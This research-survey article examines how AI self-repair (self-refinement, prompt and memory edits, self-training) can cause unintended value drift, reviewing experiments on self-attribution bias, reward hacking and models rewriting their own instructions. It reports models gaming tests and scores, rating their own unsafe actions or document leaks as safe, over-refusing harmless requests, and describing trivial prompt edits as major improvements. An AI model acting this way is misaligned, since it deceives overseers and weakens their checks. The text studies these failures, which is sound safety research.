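# Value drift as a side effect of AI self-repair

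## Self-repair in language models and what counts as a side effect

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers set by training, determine which fragment comes next. Developers usually correct flaws in a model by collecting bad answers, writing better ones and training the model on the result. Self-repair is any procedure in which the model itself finds a flaw in its answers, reasoning, instructions or weights and produces the correction.

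Researchers write about self-improvement more often than self-repair. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which a model repeatedly raises its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. Under this definition, a teacher model or an automatic checker may take part, as long as the loop runs without a person. Self-repair has the narrower aim of correcting a flaw, and it doesn't have to be repeated, since a single correction counts.

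A single set of weights or page of instructions affects nearly everything a model does, so a correction meant to fix its arithmetic can also change how it responds to a request for help with a burglary.

### Where a repair takes place

The lightest kind of repair changes only the current answer. In self-critique, a model is asked to find faults in its own draft. Self-refinement repeats critique and revision. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) prompts one model to write a draft, give specific feedback on it, and rewrite it using that feedback. The model then critiques the rewrite, with access to all earlier drafts and comments, and the cycle repeats for up to four rounds. The weights never change. The process raised GPT-4's preference score on dialogue from 25% to 75%, but its maths score only from 92.9% to 93.1%, because the models were poor at spotting their own mathematical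 mistakes. It also had a very small side effect on a task of inventing acronyms, where one quality of the answer sometimes improved while another declined.

Such a repair lasts only as long as the conversation. Each session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, begins with an empty context window (the text available to the model), so a correction from an earlier session is lost unless it was saved.

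One place to store a repair is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation and steer a model without changing its weights. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps load such a prompt at the start of every conversation, and the company revises it periodically. These revisions do not apply when programmers call the same models directly. A change to the prompt therefore lasts until the next revision and affects every conversation that runs under it, and no others. *ReCreate* (2026), a work on agents that learn from experience, lists several systems in which a model repeatedly criticises a prompt and proposes new wording, and it distinguishes these from systems that update an agent's long-term memory.

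Memory is the third place where a repair can be made. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, rewrite and delete files that persist between sessions. After a failed task, an agent might write itself a note on what went wrong, and the note will affect its later work whenever the agent reads it, until someone removes it. Agents can also share a store, so one agent's note may influence what another does. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of every change and a way to restore earlier versions, which make a bad repair in memory comparatively easy to trace and undo.

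A change to the weights has the broadest and most lasting effect, because it is present in every conversation with that version of the model, under any system prompt, and developers can undo it reliably only by going back to a saved copy. Self-training means updating the weights on tasks, answers or grades that the model itself produced. A repair first made to an answer can also be trained into the weights. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model criticised and revised its own harmful responses according to written principles, and the researchers then trained a model on the revisions.

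Agents have other changeable parts, such as their tools and the order in which they carry out steps. Whichever part changes, an agent evolves only if the update has a persistent effect on how it acts, according to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025). By that standard, a corrected answer that nobody stores does not change the model.

### Attacks, refusals and rewards

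Repairing a model requires known failures, and one way to find them is red-teaming, which means testing the model by deliberately attacking it. Automated red-teaming replaces expensive human testers with a program, usually another language model, that writes prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour. OpenAI's attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) is meant both to evaluate models and to make them more robust. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) divides the work among an attacker, a defender and an evaluator. Red-teaming becomes self-repair when a model attacks itself, or a copy of itself, and then trains on the failures.

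Researchers usually look at the refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of requests that a model declines. They need to measure it separately on harmful and harmless requests, because declining harmless ones is also a fault, called over-refusal. Safety training tends to make models refuse requests that contain alarming words. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that a word like "kill" can be enough, so a model may refuse to help someone kill a frozen computer program. It also reports that most models over-refuse more as they become safer. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training should ideally make refusal more likely only for harmful prompts and keep it near zero for all others. A single rate pooled across both sets would not show whether a model had moved toward that ideal or away from it.

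Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfills. A model can also answer a harmful request with something vague and useless, so the attack success rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of refusal training, uses one classifier to detect unsafe content and another to detect refusals in the same answers, and warns against using one measure in place of the other.

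A model can also learn to raise its score without doing what its developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) uses r* for what the developers want and r̃ for the score that stands in for it during training. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that raise r̃ while r* gets worse. For example, a programming model might rewrite the tests so that its faulty code passes. Specification gaming is the broader term for meeting the letter of any instruction or test while defeating its purpose, whether or not a reward is involved. Both matter more in self-repair because the model may supply the test as well as the correction, so a flaw can disappear from the score but remain in the model. If the model learns a habit of gaming scores, that habit is itself an unintended change.

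### Collateral value drift

"Collateral value drift" is a descriptive label, not an established term. To apply it, an investigator needs a target score, which measures the flaw, and protected scores, which measure behaviours the repair should leave alone: refusing harmful requests, reporting uncertainty, grading fairly, and sticking to the assigned task. The investigator runs every test on the original model M, repairs it, and runs every test again on the repaired model M′. The change in each protected score P is P(M′) − P(M). A change counts as collateral value drift if it lasts, bears on values, and results from the repair, but the repair did not require it. The same scores can serve as an acceptance gate, a test that a proposed change must pass before anyone adopts it.

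Published findings of this sort have several names. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended harm. Others use "self-jailbreaking" for cases where a model reasons its way past its own refusals. The Alignment Drift Hypothesis of Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal is broader. It holds that an initially well-behaved system will generally start to behave badly after enough successive modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good behaviour with fixed and unreliable tests. They compare good behaviour to a warm pot in a cold room, a special state that random change tends to destroy. But they note that bad behaviour that stays hidden from the tests is also a special state, so the hypothesis needs a reason why drift would lead there. They guess that it will prove either false or harmless.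 Collateral value drift concerns the measured effects of one repair, which could be nil or good, and doesn't predict the result of repeated modification.

Four other things are easy to mistake for value drift as a side effect. The intended repair is the easiest to rule out, if someone recorded the target in advance. For example, a drop in refusals of harmless requests is the intended result if the flaw was over-refusal. If the repair was meant to fix arithmetic instead, the same drop is a side effect, though perhaps a welcome one.

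Some further changes follow logically from a repair. Researchers have worked this out most fully for knowledge editing, which alters single facts inside a model. In an example from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), changing the team that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for might also require changing his league and country of residence. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the facts around an edit into those that should change with it and those that should stay the same. Averaged over five editing methods, the edits changed about 63% of the facts that should have changed and disturbed about 65% of those that should have stayed the same. No comparable classification exists for values. Repairing overconfidence clearly requires a model to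 say "I don't know" more often. Whether it also requires the model to decline more medical questions is debatable, which is a good reason to decide this before seeing the results.

A model's general ability may also decline. If it no longer understands what it reads or fails to finish its answers, its refusal rate will change for reasons that have little to do with values. Tests of ordinary ability help distinguish this decline from a change in values. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models to reproduce what they would have written if shown a harmless extra cue. With the cue "Excellent", one model went from complying with 31% of a set of harmful requests to complying with 97%. General decline cannot account for this change, because the model's performance on mathematics and instruction-following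 held up.

Finally, sampling noise can look like drift. Language models usually answer the same question differently on different occasions, so two tests of an unchanged model disagree. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this disagreement by testing each model twice on 180 questions about self-interest. The two readings typically differed by about three percentage points, so a two-point drift on a similar test is weak evidence that a model has changed.

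### What "value" means here

The values that researchers can observe in a model are closer to what Kaplan calls dispositions than to convictions. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a particular way, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) similarly measure the stances a model expresses, though they think of values as hidden positions behind its answers. They put 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion to models at successive points in training, and had another model classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They define value drift as a shift in the distribution of these stances.

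Asking the model about its values would be quicker, but the weights that produce its answer may themselves have changed. A model's stated values can also stay the same while its behaviour changes. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports experiments in which models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and the vocabulary of values persisted. The paper describes this as preliminary good news, but not a guarantee about behaviour.

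Measuring a model's dispositions does not show why it behaves as it does, whether it holds anything like a value in the human sense, or how it would act in situations nobody tested. A model that behaves well only when a question looks like a test will pass. The results also depend on the model's settings. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical answers, three-quarters of which were subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its replies to the self-interest questions were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice. With the reasoning switched off, the same weights gave the desired answer 30 points less often. A measured disposition therefore describes a model in a particular configuration, and a claim that nothing drifted should name that configuration.

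### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a model gets 30% of 400 reasoning problems wrong. It reviews its mistakes, writes corrected solutions and trains on them, and its error rate falls to 12%. Its developers also give it 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests before and after the training.

| Invented score | Before | After | Change (points) | Standard error (points) | Change ÷ standard error |
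|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors (target) | 30% | 12% | −18 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 95% | 88% | −7 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 4% | 3% | −1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The standard error measures how far a figure would typically stray by chance if the developers drew a fresh set of prompts. For a rate p on n prompts, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.1 points for the 95% and 1.6 points for the 88%. The standard error of the difference is √(1.1² + 1.6²), or about two points, and a 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from roughly 3 to 11 points. The 7-point fall divided by its standard error gives a ratio of about 3.6. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), chance alone produces a ratio beyond 1 about a third of the time and beyond 1.96 one time in twenty. It would produce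 a ratio of at least 3.6 about three times in ten thousand.

Because the developers used the same requests twice, they can get a more precise estimate by comparing the results request by request. If the model newly answered 34 harmful requests and newly refused 6, a net loss of 28 refusals, the standard error drops to about 1.5 points. The standard error can also rise. If the 400 requests were 40 requests in ten wordings each, they would not be independent. Miller found that allowing for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test, and with a standard error of six points, a seven-point fall would be hard to distinguish from chance.

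The drop in reasoning errors is what the developers wanted, assuming that the model did not also write the test. The one-point fall in refusals of harmless requests would be an improvement if it were real, but it amounts to only four prompts. The seven-point fall in refusals of harmful requests is worrying, because the model used to answer 20 of them and now answers 48. Someone should read those answers before calling the change harmful, since a few may be innocuous and some of the requests may have been borderline. A model that reasons better may also give more competent answers to the requests it fulfils, which the refusal rate does not measure. The 18-point gain in reasoning does not offset any of this, because the two scores measure different things.

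### Showing that self-repair is the cause

A before-and-after comparison shows that the model changed, but not whether the change came from self-repair specifically, from repair by anyone, or from training of any kind. Separating these causes takes four versions, or arms, of the same starting model. The table adds two invented outcomes for the harmful-request test.

| Arm | What happens to it | Refusals, outcome A | Refusals, outcome B |
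|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Nothing; the tests run again | 95% | 95% |
| Unrelated editing | An equal amount of training on material that has no bearing on the flaw | 89% | 95% |
| Other author | The same repair, with corrections that another model wrote | 88% | 94% |
| Self-repair | The repair, with corrections the model wrote itself | 88% | 88% |

A before-and-after study of the self-repair arm would show the same seven-point fall in both outcomes. In outcome A, any training produces six of the seven points, so the developers should look for a gentler way to train. In outcome B, almost all of the fall appears only when the model writes the repair itself. The six-point gap there between the last two arms is about three standard errors, so it would be hard to dismiss.

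Outcome A is a real possibility. Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice alone cut refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning turned off. The test had only 35 requests and the comparison was not planned in advance, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The drops are still large enough to obscure most effects that might be attributed to self-repair, and researchers cannot subtract them without an unrelated-editing arm in their study.

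Who wrote the training text can also matter, and a model's own text sometimes gives better results. In *Safety for Whom?*, replacing training answers from other sources with the model's own reduced over-refusal from 15% to 5% under one training scheme and from 25% to 4% under another. The model's own answers had also passed a check, which may explain part of the gain. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained models on refusals they had written themselves and reports an average harm rate of 4.5%, against 11.5% for a rival method on the same prompts. The rival method puts a fixed sentence about safety before the model's reasoning, so the two methods differ in more than who wrote the text.

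The arm in which another model writes the corrections is the hardest to build. If those corrections reduce reasoning errors only to 20%, a milder side effect may just reflect a weaker repair, so the arms should match in both errors fixed and amount of text used. The corrections can also pass on the other model's habits, so several outside authors would be better than one. Training results vary by chance, so each arm needs more than one run.

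The design also applies to repairs that leave the weights alone. For a system prompt or a memory file, unrelated editing means changing about as many words on some other subject. The untouched arm is still needed to detect changes to the model itself, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

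## Experiments on models judging and rewriting their own work

To repair itself, a model must judge both that something is wrong and that the proposed correction is better. A model that is lenient toward its own work will miss flaws and approve bad corrections. The cleanest experiments test for this leniency by keeping the text the same and changing only who appears to have written it. Comparing a model's ratings of its own work with its ratings of other work can't establish leniency, because its own work may be better.

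### The same work with a different apparent author

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge their own work, mainly using four datasets. In one, models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software bugs and rated how correct each patch was. In another, the researchers hid comments in the code that asked for unsafe practices, kept only the patches in which the model had complied, and asked for a rating of the security risk. In the other two, models controlled a computer or an email account and encountered phishing messages or had a chance to leak confidential documents.

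Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it. The models rated each patch or action under three conditions. In the fresh-context condition, the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn condition, it appeared as the model's own last reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

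The software's own tests showed which patches were correct. To measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones, the researchers calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. At 0.89, the ratings put about one pair in nine in the wrong order, compared with one in a hundred in a fresh context. These figures appear to come from GPT-5 rating its own patches. Its ratings of broken patches rose more than its ratings of working ones, which made the two groups harder to tell apart.

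Models also tended to judge actions as safer when the actions appeared to be their own. In one setting, a patch that followed the hidden unsafe instructions was five times as likely to be approved when the conversation implied that the model had written it. In the email test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite reversal was five to ten times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, apparently an earlier report on the same bias, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after experimenters forced them to click it.

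Telling a model in a fresh context who wrote a patch made little difference to its ratings. Its average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the researchers said the patch was the model's own, said it was another model's, or named no author. A larger budget for thinking before answering did not consistently reduce the bias in Claude Sonnet 4.

The bias is also much weaker when a model rates someone else's text put in place of its own reply. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the previous-turn and same-turn formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A self-monitoring system could therefore get excellent results when tested on a fixed set of examples and then do worse on the model's own actions. A reader of *Self-Attribution Bias*, a forum post about these experiments, wondered how much of the effect came from the rated text appearing twice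 in the conversation. The format alone does not seem to explain the effect, because other models' patches would then have received the same inflated ratings.

Self-attribution bias is a change in how a model rates a text when the same text is presented as its own. It differs from a preference for one's own style, which leads a model to pick its own text over a competing text, perhaps because it rates familiar wording highly or because its text really is better. Neither reason can explain self-attribution bias, because the wording being rated is identical.

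The bias varies by task. On ready-made essays about ethical dilemmas, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the essay appeared to be their own, Gemma 3 27B by 2.4 points. On 200 ready-made computer-use scenarios, the models showed the usual leniency even though they had not produced the actions. The prompts were short and simple, so it is unclear how large the bias would be after hours of work on a real project.

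### Loops of criticism and revision

In self-refinement, an error in one judgement can influence the next draft. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how this affects quality. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, and started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of the model, the judge, scored an essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay. They repeated this for five rounds, producing a chain of versions. Three people then scored each version against the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions from the same chain.

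With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. The researchers call this in-context reward hacking because it happens without any training. The human graders saw steady improvement on only one part of the rubric, grammar and punctuation. To check whether GPT-3.5 was simply a poor judge of essays, the researchers had another copy score each version without seeing the earlier rounds. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation depended on the loop.

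The researchers also varied how much history each copy could see. The author and the judge each saw either the last round or the last three, which gave four settings. The judge's scores diverged from the human ones when both copies saw the same rounds, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one copy saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A judge that saw three rounds could tell that the author had followed its advice even when the author saw only one, so that knowledge alone does not seem to explain the higher marks. Pan and colleagues suspect instead that two copies of a model with the same history misread the rubric in the same way. That remains a guess. With only 23 essays in each setting, a real gap could also fail to reach significance.

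The problem was milder with GPT-4. Its judge gave scores that were too high in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose again in later rounds.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, followed the same kind of error over ten rounds in six models, on translation, mathematics and writing that had to include certain words. They define self-bias as the average amount by which a model overrates its own output:

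Bias = (1/n) Σ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)

Here ŝᵢ is the model's score for output i, sᵢ is its true quality, and n is the number of outputs. Self-bias grew with further rounds on all three tasks. For translations from Yoruba into English, a graduate student graded 50 examples from the start and the end of the loop. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, with no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes as one about four rats that had developed it. After two revisions, the translation still had rats instead of mice and the human grade was unchanged, but GPT-4 had raised its own score from 11 points below perfect to perfect.

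Part of this growth could have occurred without any favouritism. The procedure kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the version before. If quality never changes and each score contains a random error with standard deviation σ, the highest of the eleven errors, from the original and ten revisions, averages about 1.6σ above zero. An impartial but noisy judge would therefore also appear to grow more generous with every round. Another experiment in the same work avoids this problem. The researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase translations from a separate system, which GPT-4 and Gemini had been underrating. After the paraphrase, all three models scored the translations higher relative to their true quality, which had generally declined. Some of the bias therefore does seem to come from models favouring their own wording.

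The loop worked better when the criticism came from outside the model. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's comments with those of a program that had access to a correct translation. The program marked the place, type and severity of each error but did not supply the correction. With this feedback, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini improved steadily. Size also helped. Self-bias levelled off after the fifth round in the largest Llama 2 model but kept growing in the two smaller ones.

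There seems to be no repeat of the essay experiment with human graders on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer study, *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), measures how much a text changes under repeated revision. GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times, with instructions to keep every claim and number. With randomness in the model's output set to the minimum, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the tenth about 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that GPT-5.5 returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared three versions of ten of these abstracts and preferred the last one each time. Evidently, repeated revision does not always move a text further and further from the original. But no human readers were asked whether the abstracts had improved, and the essay experiment gives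 reason to distrust a preference shared by two language models.

Revisions of other texts can go much further. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares revisions by people with revisions by GPT-5-mini, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. GPT-5-mini started from the same human essays and had comments from human experts. Its revisions moved the essays further than the human revisions did, mostly in one common direction, and into a region that contained no human essays. This happened even when the model was told to make minimal edits. Such a shift shows that the content changed, but not that it got worse or that the essay now expresses different values.

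### Correct answers that become wrong

When a question has a right answer, researchers can check whether revision made a model's answer better or worse. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, includes this comparison for five models that answer without extended thinking. Self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better, a net loss of 2.1% in accuracy. In about 70% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had identified a fault that didn't exist. Checking a solution in this field often takes nearly as much knowledge as producing one, so models struggle to check their answers to problems they find hard.

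The result also depends on how good the answers were to begin with. Let a be the share of answers that are correct at first, r the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes, and s the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)r − as

Suppose that a model reviewing its own answers fixes 20% of the wrong ones and spoils 3% of the correct ones. On hard problems, where it starts at 50% accuracy, it gains 8.5 points. On easy problems, where it starts at 90%, it loses 0.7 points, because there are few errors left to fix and many correct answers to spoil.

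In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models from the ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek families wavered between answers even on simple factual questions when they had to correct themselves without outside feedback. Repeating the question, or training the model on a few examples, reduced the problem.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of 2025 models, covering 34 models and 1,000 problems in fields from law to mathematics. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. Over five rounds of revision without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 23.4% to 21.8%. When told which criteria its answers had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 improved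 from 18.7% to 98.4%.

Much of the difficulty is in finding the fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score reached 75.8% when it had the checklist during its revisions, without directions on how to meet it, so it could evidently make many of the corrections once it knew what to look for. DeepSeek-R1's average changed little with revision, even though many individual results changed. In its second revision, 19.1% of its judgeable answers went from correct to incorrect and 8.1% went from incorrect to correct. These percentages presumably count single criteria, since the share of answers that met the whole checklist hardly changed.

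An incorrect draft can lower a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't favor that draft. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems with incorrect solutions, usually written by another model, and asked them to check each solution before solving the problem themselves. On the harder problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, seeing the incorrect draft reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%. The strongest models lost far less. GPT-5 was almost unaffected on those problems. On the 2025 set, its accuracy fell from 88% to 82%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 94% to 90%.

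Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. In an arithmetic puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of two solutions, attempts made after seeing the bad draft resembled it more closely than attempts made without it. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its own answers, its accuracy declined from round to round, whereas taking a majority vote among independent attempts improved it. The problems were deliberately difficult ones that models solve only some of the time, so the losses would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix. Still, the experiment suggests that self-correction can fail because the old attempt influences the new one, even when the model is not lenient toward its own work.

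Models do catch many of their own errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers planted mistakes in a model's reasoning and let it continue. Every model recovered in some cases, including models not advertised as having this skill, but all except DeepSeek-R1 scored noticeably lower than they did without the planted mistakes. Together with the failures above, these results show that models can check their own reasoning, but not reliably.

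### Separating the author from the judge

If the shared conversation causes the leniency, the obvious remedy is to judge the work in a separate context. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action and the record that led up to it into a new one. Asking a follow-up question in the same conversation gives a less reliable verdict, but it is easy to build and takes less computation because the system can reuse earlier results. The essay experiment also supports separation, though there the copies only needed different amounts of history.

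*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) directly tested the remedy of reviewing work in a fresh session and found a weaker result. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, significantly better than the 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session to establish a difference. An earlier version of the work had reported a clear advantage for the fresh session over the single review, but this disappeared after Song averaged all the runs and excluded one whose records might not be genuine model output. The remaining records are also unverified.

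The two findings may be compatible. Song planted the errors, and self-attribution bias is weakest for work that a model did not produce. The experiment could therefore understate how much a fresh session helps with a model's own mistakes.

Reviewing its work in a fresh session does not give a model knowledge it lacks. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, asked 11 models to convert short programs from Python 2, an obsolete version of the programming language, to Python 3. Some converted programs ran without error messages but gave different results from the originals. The researchers then showed each model its own conversion in a separate request, without saying who had written it. The models approved 83 of 262 such faulty conversions (31.7%). Several models caught all of their own, while one approved all of its own. In one case, that model correctly explained that the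 two versions of Python divide whole numbers differently, but still concluded that the program's behaviour was unchanged.

A different model may miss different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up using the same 30 pieces, paired one fresh-session review by Claude with one by another company's model. Together they found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews by Claude. The pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may come more from a better reviewer than from a different one. A lightweight outside model was no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

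The judge can also solve the problem itself before assessing the proposed answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school mathematics with small Qwen3 models. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the proposed answer. The gain depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. If it accepts only answers that match its own, it accepts a wrong one only when it makes the same mistake, so its false approval rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. The method suits school mathematics better than essays or questions about whether an action is harmful, which have no single answer to match.

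### From a bad verdict to a lasting change

None of these experiments shows collateral value drift, because their effects end with the conversation. Self-attribution bias is not drift, because it is present before any repair. Most of the loops were evaluated on the quality of essays, translations or calculations, which provides little evidence about values.

A model's faulty judgment of its own work can cause a lasting change if the result is saved. Suppose an agent with a memory file forwards a confidential document, rates the action as harmless in the same conversation, and saves a note that such requests are fine to fulfil. In later sessions, the agent reads the note without seeing the events that led to it, and may act on it. The same can happen when a model approves its own revision of a system prompt.

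Training also preserves a model's verdicts, but less visibly. In a common arrangement, a model writes many answers, judges them, and trains on those it approves. For example, a model might write 1,000 corrections to a program, of which 800 are sound, 150 have flaws that it detects when judging, and 50 have a security flaw that it always misses. It approves the 800 and the 50, and reports no flaws in any of them. The share of flawed corrections falls from 20% to 5.9%, but the share with the security flaw rises from 5% to 5.9%, because the same 50 are now among 850 corrections instead of 1,000. A model that learned to reproduce the approved set would make fewer mistakes overall but slightly more of the kind the judge misses.

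The increase is small here because the judge only rejects. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a large pool gives the judge's errors more weight. In the Yoruba translations, Xu and colleagues had models pick their best attempt from pools of different sizes, as they would when selecting training data. Llama 2 7B's self-bias rose from 8.8 points with one attempt to 20.9 with the best of 32. Xu and colleagues did not train those models further, but Zhou used a model's verdicts as its training signal. The model's approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%.

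This process can shift a model's values only if the flaws it overlooks involve values, as they would if it approved its own unsafe code or leaks of private documents and then trained on them. Khullar and colleagues documented such approvals but did not train a model on them, so the effect of that training is an inference. Grading every answer in a fresh context would remove much of the leniency that comes from the conversation. The model would still miss flaws that it cannot recognise in anyone's work, and because those flaws follow a pattern, collecting more examples would not average them out.

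## Experiments on models that rewrite their own instructions

A model that rewrites its own system prompt has to decide which changes to keep and when to stop. Oleg Stroganov studied both decisions in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, using 54 runs with six models that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

Each run began with an empty system prompt. The model drafted a prompt, held test conversations with a copy of itself running under the draft, and wrote down what it found. It could then discard the draft or adopt it as the new system prompt. Each time it adopted a draft, it left a message for the next round about what it had changed and why. The run ended if the model declared that no further change would help. Otherwise it normally ended at the twentieth prompt.

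Each model ran three times under each of three directives. "Freedom" set no goal and allowed the model to do nothing. "Happiness" told the model to make itself happier, and specified that this meant the model, not the user. "Improvement" told the model to create a better version of itself and let it decide what "better" meant. All three directives described stopping as acceptable.

### When the models stopped

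| Model | Runs the model chose to end | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 67% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 22% | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4% |

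Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped after one to three commits, while GPT-4o ended only one of its nine runs. Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's improvement runs continue past the usual limit to see whether it would eventually stop, but it had not done so by the 101st prompt. The models ended 83% of runs under the freedom directive but only 39% under the improvement directive. Whether GPT-5.1 and Grok-4 stopped depended mostly on which directive they had.

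Each cell had three runs, so one different outcome would change its rate by 33 percentage points. The contrast between 18 out of 18 for the two Claude models and one out of nine for GPT-4o is too large for this to explain, but the order of the models in between is uncertain. Grok-4's improvement runs ended at a technical limit after 18 or 19 commits, so it might have stopped later. The companies may also add hidden instructions, which could explain part of the difference between models.

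The models that kept rewriting their instructions often made tiny changes and described them as major ones. Grok-4 once added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward". GPT-4o's fiftieth prompt kept the eight sections of its forty-ninth and changed adjectives, such as "Enhanced" to "Unbounded". Gemini-3 Pro, under the happiness directive, invented a new character for itself at each step and criticized the previous one. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, and in the next prompt it replaced the Gardener with the Resonator.

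### Whether the new prompts were better

Stroganov checked a sample of the improvement commits with a blind comparison. He took a question the model had used in its own tests and generated two new answers, one under the old prompt and one under the new. The same model, running under the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it chose the same answer both times. Gemini-3 Pro had gone out of service by then, which left five models and 76 comparisons.

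| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

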